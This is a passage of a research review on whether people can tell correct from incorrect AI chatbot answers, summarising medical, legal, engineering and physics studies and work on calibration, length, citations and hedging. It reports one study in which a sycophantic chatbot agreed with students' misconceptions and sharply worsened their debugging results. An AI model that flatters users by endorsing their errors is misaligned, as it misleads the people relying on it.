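A panel of ten can show that a pattern is possible, but not how common it is. The laypeople were about 25 on average, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree. The correlations are even less certain. Five physician scores, three lay scores and three models give 45 possible pairings, so two or three would probably reach the usual threshold for significance by chance alone. The study also provides little evidence about catching errors, because physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for any model.

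The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes an experiment by Zada and colleagues that found a larger disagreement. Expert and non-expert evaluators agreed on only 34% of ChatGPT-4.0's answers to self-diagnosis questions, though this figure alone doesn't show which group accepted too many answers.

### A study in which readers caught more errors

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports an online survey in which lay readers did much better. In August 2025, 115 people judged 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. On average, they rated 75% of the correct answers and 23% of the incorrect ones as accurate. The share of participants who rated an answer as accurate ranged from 62% to 87% for correct answers and from 11% to 36% for incorrect ones.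 Whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative made little difference, though participants tended to see it as confident either way.

The design probably made the errors easier to spot. Participants saw three answers about each problem, two correct and one incorrect, so they could notice when one contradicted the others. The researchers had also asked an AI tool to write the inaccurate answers, and such errors may be more obvious than a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. No clinician checked which answers were accurate. Participants could also choose a neutral response, so the 77% who didn't accept the wrong advice includes some who were undecided.

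Still, most lay readers did not accept the bad advice. Acceptance ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for the headache. Heartburn is familiar to many people, so readers may have known enough to judge that advice. But each problem had only one incorrect answer, so the difference could also come from how each answer was written. The false positive rate probably depends as much on the kind of error as on the reader.

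### Newer models and the missing lay user

Several other tests from 2026 used newer models but did not include lay users. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026. Across 960 responses to cases written by clinicians, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on how researchers set up the test. Neither study measured whether a patient would have noticed the bad advice.

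*Hx2Dx* (2026) came closer to a real conversation by having seven models question simulated patients about 1,000 published cases. The best model reached a correct or partially correct diagnosis in 54.4% of the cases. This suggests that newer models still have difficulty gathering information, but simulated patients are a poor substitute for people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the humans. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios humans would find hard.

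Users with some medical training can benefit greatly from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a model chose the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. The students may have known which findings to give the model and which suggestions made sense. But their cases and task differed from those in Bean's experiment, so training may not fully explain the difference in results.

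Medical training does not remove the influence of citations either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians could change their answers after seeing a model's advice. A supporting citation made them more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct. When their first answer was wrong, the rate at which they adopted correct advice rose from 34% to 77%. When their first answer was right, the rate at which they resisted incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%.

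A more direct test of lay users took place between April and July 2025. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people, almost five times as many as Bean and colleagues did. According to Veeva's listing, the trial compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, and compared both groups' answers with their own first guesses. Its results would help show whether chatbots still fail to improve lay users' decisions. The other 2026 studies can't settle that, because they tested models alone or used simulated patients or people with medical training.

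### Good ratings and poor decisions

After Bean's experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. Yet they had been worse at naming relevant conditions and no better at choosing what to do. A study that collected only their opinions would have made GPT-4o look helpful.

People also report being more cautious in everyday life than the ratings might suggest. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. About half of those 63 had followed the advice, but only about a fifth had checked it against another source. Both shares were smaller than for search engines or health websites. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology,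 head and neck surgery* (2026), patients at one clinic gave chatbot answers a median score of 5 for comprehensibility and 4 for medical accuracy. They evidently don't assume that a clear answer is correct, though general doubts about chatbots won't help them identify which answers are wrong.

Rating studies mainly show the danger of accepting bad advice, but outcome studies show that people also fail to get good advice or don't use it when they do. When given the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the best course of action in 64.7% of cases, while people using any of the three models did so in fewer than 44.2%. Someone who entered every detail and followed GPT-4o's recommendation exactly would usually have done better than the participants who used their own judgment. Teaching people to be more sceptical might protect them from bad advice, but it could also make them reject more good advice unless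 they learn to tell the two apart.

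## Experiments with legal, scientific and engineering answers

In most of the medical studies, doctors had graded the answers for accuracy, so researchers could tell when a reader was wrong. The largest experiment on legal advice had no such grading, which limits what its results can show about how well readers judged the advice.

### Legal advice from lawyers and GPT-4o

Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three online experiments with 288 adults living in the UK. The researchers prepared 18 short problems in traffic, planning and property law, inspired by questions on a Reddit forum. A UK lawyer for each field answered that field's problems, and GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered all 18. In the first two experiments, each participant read all 18 problems, nine with a lawyer's answer and nine with GPT-4o's. Participants rated from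 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

| Experiment | People | Source of the advice | Lawyers' advice | GPT-4o's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Hidden | 6.74 | 7.23 |
| 1 | 50 | Shown | 7.30 | 7.42 |
| 2 | 78 | Hidden | 6.82 | 7.08 |

When the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice, and the second experiment confirmed this with new participants. The difference was half a point at most, and people were fairly willing to act on both kinds of advice. When the source was shown, the difference was not statistically significant. But the evidence that showing the source changed people's preference is weak, since the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if it did as if it didn't.

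Survey respondents in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) generally trusted language models less than experts. Yet experiment participants who knew which advice came from a lawyer didn't rate it above GPT-4o's, so general distrust of AI may do little to lower someone's opinion of a particular answer.

In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed whether a lawyer or a language model had written each answer. They scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one answer of each kind, a typical participant had a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's answer as more likely to be by a lawyer. This shows some ability to identify the author, but not that participants could recognise good advice.

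### Shorter but more complex

GPT-4o's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so people preferred the shorter advice. It was also harder to read. GPT-4o scored 72 and the lawyers 57 on Lix, a readability formula based on sentence length and the share of long words, where a score of 60 already counts as "very difficult". Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the result would be some evidence against the idea that text is more convincing when it is easier to read, at least in a field where people expect experts to sound difficult.

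The answers differed in other ways too. In one case, a landlord had said a dog was fine and then threatened eviction under a "no pets" clause. The lawyer discussed at length whether a conversation can change a written lease, and called one of the tenant's arguments hard to make. GPT-4o said the promise might count if the tenant had evidence of it, and suggested negotiating or contacting a housing charity. Participants were asked how confident they would feel acting on the advice, so they may have preferred answers that proposed an action. Three of GPT-4o's answers also opened with words such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed for the third experiment. These words may have helped GPT-4o a little in the first two experiments, but three answers out of 18 could hardly account for the whole preference.

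### Nobody graded the legal advice

Schneiders and colleagues did not evaluate whether any of the advice was accurate, so their results can't show that people were wrong to prefer GPT-4o's advice. The results also give no false positive rate.

Some of the advice was probably wrong, because GPT-4o and the lawyers sometimes contradicted each other. One homeowner asked about a metal fence after the council refused permission and objected to its colour. GPT-4o advised complying with the council. The lawyer said that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, someone who followed GPT-4o's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. In another case, a driver's ticket cited a "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted the name and described an offence of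 obstruction, while the lawyer concluded that the ticket probably referred to a different offence under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. Participants saw only one answer to each problem, so they could not notice such conflicts.

In other cases, the model's advice may be better than the human expert's. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) scored advice on a consumer complaint, and the human expert scored lower than every model tested, including ChatGPT 3.5. One expert and one complaint are weak evidence about lawyers in general, but preferring AI advice is not in itself an error.

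### People who acted on legal advice from AI

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 Reddit posts from 2023 to early 2026 in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. About 90% mentioned ChatGPT. Only 17.3% described checking the AI's output against another model, a legal source or a professional. In 19.6% of the discussions, people asked Reddit users to assess the output before taking their next step.

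Owens and colleagues conclude that people mostly act on AI advice because it sounds like a lawyer and reassures them. Their counts support a weaker claim, since people who didn't mention checking the advice may still have checked it. And in 77% of the posts, people had used AI to draft letters or other documents, which are partly meant to sound like a lawyer wrote them. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a letter that cited the law. The user learned that the letter worked, but not whether its legal argument was sound, and the landlord may not have known either.

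*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 chatbot models released since 2023. It found that newer models increasingly do work that courts reserve for lawyers, and that they recommend a lawyer less often than older models do when the stakes are high.

### Circuit problems with official solutions

Engineering courses often have official solutions against which answers can be checked. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, used ten undergraduate questions about digital logic, the design of circuits that store and process ones and zeros. Their 24 participants were taking a course on the subject or had recently finished one. For each question, a student picked two of three models (GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku) and said whether one, both or neither had answered correctly. A separate AI model from Perplexity compared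 the answers with the official solutions.

None of the models matched the official solution on any of the first seven questions. Even so, the students marked a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgments on those questions.

One question showed a circuit diagram and asked in what order the circuit counts. The official answer was 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and back to 0. GPT and Claude described an ordinary counter that runs from 0 to 7, and Gemini described one that runs from 0 to 5. Much of what they wrote would have been true of a standard textbook circuit, but this one was wired differently. A student could find the error only by tracing the signals through the diagram step by step, which is the work many people ask a chatbot to do.

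The 68% is the share of judgments in which students accepted at least one of two wrong answers. The false positive rate per answer therefore lies between 34%, if students who went wrong always picked just one, and 68%, if they always picked both. Three of the four options named at least one answer as correct, so a student choosing at random would have gone wrong 75% of the time.

The grading was strict as well. On two of the seven questions, all three models designed circuits that did the required job but ignored the connections the question specified, so a student who accepted those answers was partly right. When the researchers pressed Gemini about the counting question, it replied that the official answer depended on timing that the diagram didn't settle. The students also knew which model had written each answer, so GPT's reputation may have helped it win the most votes for correctness,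 consistency and confidence.

Confidence did not always persuade the students. Even when they rejected every answer to a question, they often described the models as confident. On the last two questions, which matched standard textbook circuits, all three models were right and students rated them highly.

### Physics students and flawed explanations

An experiment from the early months of ChatGPT separated good writing from correctness more carefully. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) analysed ratings by 97 physics students at the University of Göttingen. The students read four answers to each of three mechanics questions and rated each answer's scientific accuracy and language from 1 to 5. The researchers presented all four answers as ChatGPT's, but had written one themselves as a correct solution.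 The other three came from a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, and all were wrong, incomplete or misleading.

The easiest question was whether a solid or a hollow cylinder rolls down a slope faster, and most of the students had solved it a few weeks earlier. Students rated the correct solution 4.03 for accuracy. The published averages imply that they rated ChatGPT's answers about 2.1 for accuracy but 3.6 for language. So students who knew the material could recognise that an answer was well written but wrong.

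The hardest question was why scraps of paper collect in the middle of a glass of water after someone stirs it. Friction at the bottom of the glass creates an inward flow there, which carries the scraps with it. One of ChatGPT's answers mentioned a "buoyancy effect" and said the scraps come to rest in the middle through the "natural balancing of the currents", which restates the puzzle in technical language. Of all the flawed answers, this one received ratings closest to the correct solution's. Dahlkemper and colleagues write in their abstract that students rated the two equally. In their statistical test, however, students' ratings of the correct solution were significantly higher for accuracy (*p* = 0.01), though not for language.

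The students also estimated how well they would have done on each question in an exam. On the two easier questions, students who expected to do well distinguished the correct solution from the flawed answers more sharply. On the hardest question, expecting to do well made almost no difference, perhaps because few students really understood the topic.

Students who rated an answer's language highly also tended to rate its accuracy highly, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. Good writing may have made answers seem more accurate, but answers that made sense may also have seemed better written because they were easier to follow. After the researchers adjusted for the language ratings, the answers still differed in perceived accuracy, though by less, so the students were evidently responding to the physics as well as the writing.

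### How separate criteria merged

People may not judge accuracy separately even when asked to score it separately. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers by ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral's LeChat without knowing which chatbot had written them. The questions were about general knowledge, not science, and came in three rounds. The first round covered recent events, and the second covered everyday problems, such as a bus passenger's rights after a delay. The third used misleading questions, some about things that didn't exist.

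In the first round, evaluators scored criteria such as correctness, depth, relevance, consistency and bias from 1 to 5. Their comments showed that they were mixing these up, for example by judging correctness partly on how detailed an answer was and by confusing relevance with consistency. For the second round, the researchers removed the names of the criteria and kept only the questions about them, but the confusion continued. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators had reduced the criteria to a few general impressions of whether an answer seemed complete, clear and natural. These impressions also varied between evaluators. The three of them gave one travel-planning answer the lowest, middle and highest scores for relevance.

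The evaluators tended to treat long, dense answers as better. One complained that a clear and complete answer was "too brief". On bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat 386, but the researchers found no matching gain in quality. More references often made an answer seem more credible, even when the links were broken or irrelevant, though evaluators sometimes marked down answers with good sources. The evidence on references comes mainly from the later rounds, because a copying mistake kept the researchers from assessing citations in the first round.

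In the third round, evaluators only had to report errors. When asked about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly answered that the charter didn't exist, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the contradiction.

The three evaluators and the two analysts who interpreted their judgments all belonged to the research team, so the results are best read as a close description of how a few people went wrong. The results can't show whether fatigue worsened the evaluators' judgment, because the questions and the scoring method changed from round to round. But the evaluators were academics who knew they were looking for AI errors, so a lack of warning can't explain the errors they missed.

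### A chatbot that agreed too readily

In all these rating studies, the answers were fixed before anyone read them. In a conversation, a chatbot can also adapt its answers to what the user already believes. Agreement is a surface cue, because a user can notice it without knowing whether the answer is correct. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are mistaken.

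The researchers recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student tried to repair two programs, each with four planted mistakes, that trained a model to make predictions, such as whether someone has a high income. Students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then spent 10 to 15 minutes working with a chatbot. They used a highly agreeable chatbot for one program and a less agreeable one for the other, in varying order. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and for both, another AI model that had seen the solutions first listed the user's likely misconceptions. The researchers then instructed only the highly agreeable chatbot to support the user's ideas.

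Students' repaired programs scored 0% for no improvement and 100% for performing as well as a fully corrected program. Students averaged 49% with the less agreeable chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% average was not significantly different from zero. Individual results varied widely.

Students asked questions based on misconceptions, and followed the chatbot's advice, about equally often with both chatbots. But with the agreeable chatbot they spent 47% of their time on work that the researchers classed as overreliance, compared with 3% with the other. One student followed the agreeable chatbot through several rounds of fixing code unrelated to the real problem, and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

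Most students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. When asked to compare the chatbots, 12 of the 24 reported no difference and five mentioned other things, such as formatting or tone. Only seven described something related to agreement. Students also gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness and reliability. They recognised that their programs had improved more with the less agreeable chatbot, and that it had offered more alternative ideas. But some thought the difference came from how well they had worded their questions.

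The agreeable chatbot also gave worse advice. In a test with questions based on misconceptions, an AI judge found the less agreeable chatbot more accurate in 68% of comparisons and the agreeable one in 23%. The experiment shows that students often failed to recognise bad advice when it supported their own ideas, but it doesn't show that an agreeable tone alone does harm. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. A normal chatbot doesn't receive a list of the user's misconceptions, and people don't always begin by stating a theory.

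### Comparing the fields

| Study | Who judged | Who or what determined correctness | Features linked to approval or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiders and colleagues | 288 UK adults | Nobody | Possibly complex wording |
| Thota and colleagues | 24 students | An AI judge with official solutions | Confident, coherent explanation |
| Dahlkemper and colleagues | 97 students | Researchers and physics staff | Good language, but also correct physics |
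| Oliveira and colleagues | 3 researchers | Two colleagues | Length and number of references |
| Bo and colleagues | 24 students | Planted mistakes with known fixes | Agreement with the user |

The most common cue is an orderly explanation in the language of the field. Even for this cue, the evidence is mostly indirect, because none of these studies varied the wording while keeping the content the same. Length has no consistent effect. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* liked long answers, but the UK adults preferred the shorter legal advice. A fair test has to change the length of the same answer. Agreement appears as a cue only in the machine-learning experiment, because that was the only one in which the chatbot responded to what participants believed.

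Knowledge seems to help people recognise wrong answers mainly on familiar material. The physics students recognised wrong answers to a problem they had already solved, but had more difficulty with an unfamiliar one. Most people who ask a chatbot about a lease have no such preparation. They might therefore do worse than the students in these experiments, although the students faced questions that the models often got wrong.

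Small samples leave the size of these effects uncertain. If 17 of 24 students fail to notice a chatbot's agreeableness, the true share among similar students could plausibly be from about 51% to 85%. The studies also used few questions, with seven for the 68% figure and three in physics, so adding participants wouldn't remove all of the uncertainty. The lawyers' advice in each field all came from one person, whose writing style may have affected the ratings.

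The physics study came closest to measuring the verification gap. Physics staff rated ChatGPT's flawed answers lower than the students did and tended to rate the correct solutions higher. But only three staff members rated every answer to the hardest question, which is too few to estimate the size of the gap.

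## How length, errors and wording change readers' confidence

Some experiments change one feature of an AI answer at a time, which makes it clearer what readers respond to. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied length and stated confidence separately in a study of 301 people in the US. They also compared readers' confidence in each answer with the probability the model had assigned to it, which readers never saw. Nature Machine Intelligence published the final version of the paper in 2025.

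### Reading confidence from a model's probabilities

Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, answered four-option exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The researchers measured each model's confidence and produced an explanation in four steps:

1. They gave the model the question and options, and recorded the probabilities it computed for the start of its reply.
2. They kept the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and rescaled them to add up to one.
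3. They took the most probable letter as the model's answer and its rescaled probability as the model's confidence.
4. They gave the model its own answer and asked it to write an explanation.

The paper illustrates this with a toy example in which the model picks C with a confidence of 0.46. This confidence is C's share of the total probability the model gives to the four letters. With invented numbers, if the model gives A a probability of 0.20, B 0.10, C 0.40 and D 0.17, and the remaining 0.13 goes to other text, the four letters add up to 0.87, and 0.40 divided by 0.87 is 0.46. A reader who sees the question and the explanation, but not the 0.46, puts the chance that C is right at 0.95. The right answer is A. If the model's confidence is accurate, about 46 of every 100 answers given with that confidence are right, while this reader would expect 95.

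The third model, a small version of GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a few words. Because there was no list of options to compare, the researchers showed the model its own answer and asked whether that answer was true or false. They used the rescaled probability of "true" as the model's confidence.

Each participant estimated the chance that each of 40 answers was right. With the exam questions, participants then also chose an answer themselves.

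### Two gaps between readers and models

Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers that someone rates at 80% turn out to be right. The *calibration gap* is the difference between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues assess it by calculating an "expected calibration error" for each. They sort answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right, and average the differences:

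error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a reader gives ten answers a 90% chance of being correct and six are, then gives ten more a 60% chance and five are. The differences are 0.30 and 0.10, so the error is 0.20.

The *discrimination gap* is how much worse readers' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the model's internal confidence does. Separation is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A reader can score well and still be badly calibrated, for example by giving every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong one 90%.

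| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Small GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, wording matched to model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
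| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, wording matched to model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The discrimination gap was large for all three models. Readers of ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, slightly better than guessing, while the models' internal confidence scored at least 0.75. The calibration gap was less consistent. On the exam questions, readers' calibration error was about 0.15 higher than the models', mainly because readers were too confident. On trivia it was only 0.02 higher, partly because the small GPT-4o's confidence tended to be too low.

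The choice of questions may have made some readers look more overconfident than they would be in everyday use. The researchers wanted questions from every level of model confidence, so they included many hard ones. The small version of GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have been too confident. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2. It was right about half the time on both the full set and the selected questions, but its readers had the largest calibration error.

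Readers also had little chance to notice doubt in the explanations, because the models had already answered when the researchers asked them to justify their answers. A chatbot that reasons before it answers might show more doubt. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging the answers.

### Three lengths and three levels of stated confidence

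In the second experiment, 179 of the participants read answers that the models had written in nine styles, which combined a long, short or missing explanation with low, medium or high confidence. For a question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, the three versions without an explanation began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and then gave only the answer, velocity. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

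Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they didn't. The extra words could not have made the answers more accurate, because the researchers had fixed each answer before the model explained it. They also didn't help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Readers' scores on this measure, called discrimination, were 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

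A long explanation contains more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment doesn't show that padding alone would have the same effect. Length may also have a different effect when people are looking for errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's reasoning on 15 critical-thinking questions. In seven cases, the researchers planted an error in the final conclusion. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, compared with 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But each length had only two or three of the seven errors, so one obvious error could have produced the higher rate for medium-length answers.

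In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the confidence an answer expressed strongly affected readers' confidence in it. Readers were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began "I am sure", whichever model had written them. However, asking a model to explain its doubts sometimes changed the content too. One uncertain explanation of the carts question gave velocity as the answer, then ended by naming a different option as correct. The researchers checked their results in a second experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure, and found the same pattern.

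### Matching the words to the model's confidence

If readers respond to wording, a chatbot could help them by sounding unsure when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit with a simple rule. For GPT-3.5, the rule used "not sure" when confidence was 0.65 or below, "somewhat sure" between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" above that. The reader in the toy example would have seen "I am not sure", because the model's confidence was 0.46.

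Participants had seen the different wordings regardless of the model's confidence, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to follow the rule. In those ratings, both gaps were narrower than with ordinary explanations for all three models. For GPT-3.5, the discrimination gap fell from about 0.16 to 0.06. On trivia, readers' calibration error fell below the model's own.

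These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, and no participant used a chatbot that consistently followed the rule. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried, which is lower than the 0.694 at the chosen cut-offs but still better than the 0.589 with ordinary explanations.

Better judgments of the model did not lead to better answers. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve their choices. Lay readers who are warned that an answer is doubtful still need someone who knows the right one.

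### Answers with deliberate mistakes

Wording and length affect readers' confidence, but a fair comparison also has to measure how much readers care about errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of its answer to each of 40 general questions, then corrected them by hand where necessary. Some versions were correct, while others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind was written at about 100 words and at about 50. Judges saw two versions side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie.

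The judges included 377 crowd workers, who made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 "experts", who made 200. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. An answer with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

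| Flaw | Points lost with crowd workers | Points lost with experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 |
| Grammar mistakes | 76 | 54 |
| Correct, but half as long | 121 | 133 |

The points are losses relative to the correct 100-word answer. Crowd workers penalised shortness almost twice as much as several major errors, and grammar mistakes slightly more than major errors. Experts penalised major errors twice as much as shortness and five times as much as bad grammar. The abstract reports that judges rated answers with factual errors above short or ungrammatical ones, but when the errors were major, only crowd workers did this. The crowd workers' ratings imply that a 100-word answer with several major errors would beat a correct 50-word answer 58% of the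 time, while the experts' ratings imply that the correct short answer would win 69% of the time.

Lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. One answer with major errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and at least five hours of Netflix, which most adults could recognise as bad advice. Some crowd workers may have read carelessly. Random clicking would shrink every penalty, but it wouldn't make the penalty for shortness larger than the penalty for major errors, so the workers do seem to have responded to length. The experts' figures are less certain because they come from few comparisons.

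Even when crowd workers rated accuracy separately, they scored short answers with several major errors almost as high as correct short answers (955 versus 963). Language models were imperfect judges too. GPT-4 took off more points for bad grammar (711) than for several major errors (621).

### Explanations and citations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effects of explanations and sources separately for right and wrong answers. In August 2024, 308 US adults answered eight two-choice questions with help from answers based on GPT-4o's output. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a trial run answered correctly, which may be why participants often found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones.

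When answers came with no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 67% of right answers and 78% of wrong ones. Adding an explanation raised these figures to 78% and 83%. Adding only sources raised agreement with right answers to 73% but lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%. Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One combined the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with population figures that put the share at about half. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

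The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the wrong answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but didn't open any. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so opening them may not explain the whole difference.

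Bad citations can gain readers' trust too. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI search summaries on topics such as inflation and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust in the same text, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even random citations raised trust, though participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Both experiments measured trust, so they don't show that readers accepted more wrong answers. But a reader who counts references without opening them would miss the evidence that helped people in the GPT-4o experiment.

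### Newer models and readers with something at stake

Steyvers and colleagues paid participants a flat $5 or $8, so careless estimates didn't reduce their pay. Palod and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct judgment and used the newer DeepSeek R1, but still found limited benefits from explanations. Without an explanation, participants accepted roughly 60% of right answers and just over half of wrong ones. With an argument for the answer, those figures rose to 74% and 58%. With arguments for and against it, they were 68% and 47%.

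A third group saw the model's full reasoning, the long text it produces before answering. This group accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, so the reasoning raised acceptance only of right answers, although Palod and colleagues conclude that it persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. The group judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments on both sides. Each group had only 25 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so differences of a few points could be chance.

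Matching a chatbot's wording to its confidence will help readers only if that confidence is a good guide to whether its answers are correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are still too confident on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the confidence that 15 models stated when asked, using 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Stated confidence can differ from a model's internal probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were worse calibrated when an answer appeared as their own than when it appeared to come from the user.

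The questions in these experiments were also much simpler than many that people bring to a doctor or lawyer. The trivia answers had a median length of two words, so one probability could describe the whole answer. A page of legal advice may contain an account of the law, a deadline and a suggestion to negotiate, each with a different chance of being right. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), researchers still need to work out how to define confidence and correctness for such open-ended answers.

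## Whether saying "I'm not sure" makes readers more careful

If a chatbot wrote "I'm not sure" whenever it was likely to be wrong, lay readers would have a warning they could use without knowing the subject. Linguists call such wording a hedge. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence. But hedges can reliably reduce overreliance only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones and readers act on them, for example by looking elsewhere or asking a professional.

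### Hedging every answer

In an invented example, three chatbots each give 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, but hedge differently. A reader takes every hedged answer to a professional who always recognises an error, and accepts the rest. The table compares the three chatbots.

| | Hedges every answer | Hedges 40 answers at random | Hedges 40 answers, mostly wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a hedge (of 70) | 70 | 28 | 18 |
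| Wrong answers with a hedge (of 30) | 30 | 12 | 22 |
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong | No such answers | 30% | 13% |
| Errors caught | 30 in 100 checks | 12 in 40 checks | 22 in 40 checks |

If 30 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong and all 100 have a hedge, the hedges don't help the reader find the errors. The reader should put the chance that any given answer is wrong at 30% with or without the hedge, and would still have to check all 100 answers to catch every error. The notice in many chat windows that the chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness. It may correct someone who thought the chatbot was always right, but it doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt.

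The third chatbot hedges 73% of its wrong answers and 26% of its right ones. A reader who checks every hedged answer makes 40 checks and catches nearly three quarters of the errors. However well the chatbot places its hedges, a reader who ignores them catches no errors.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

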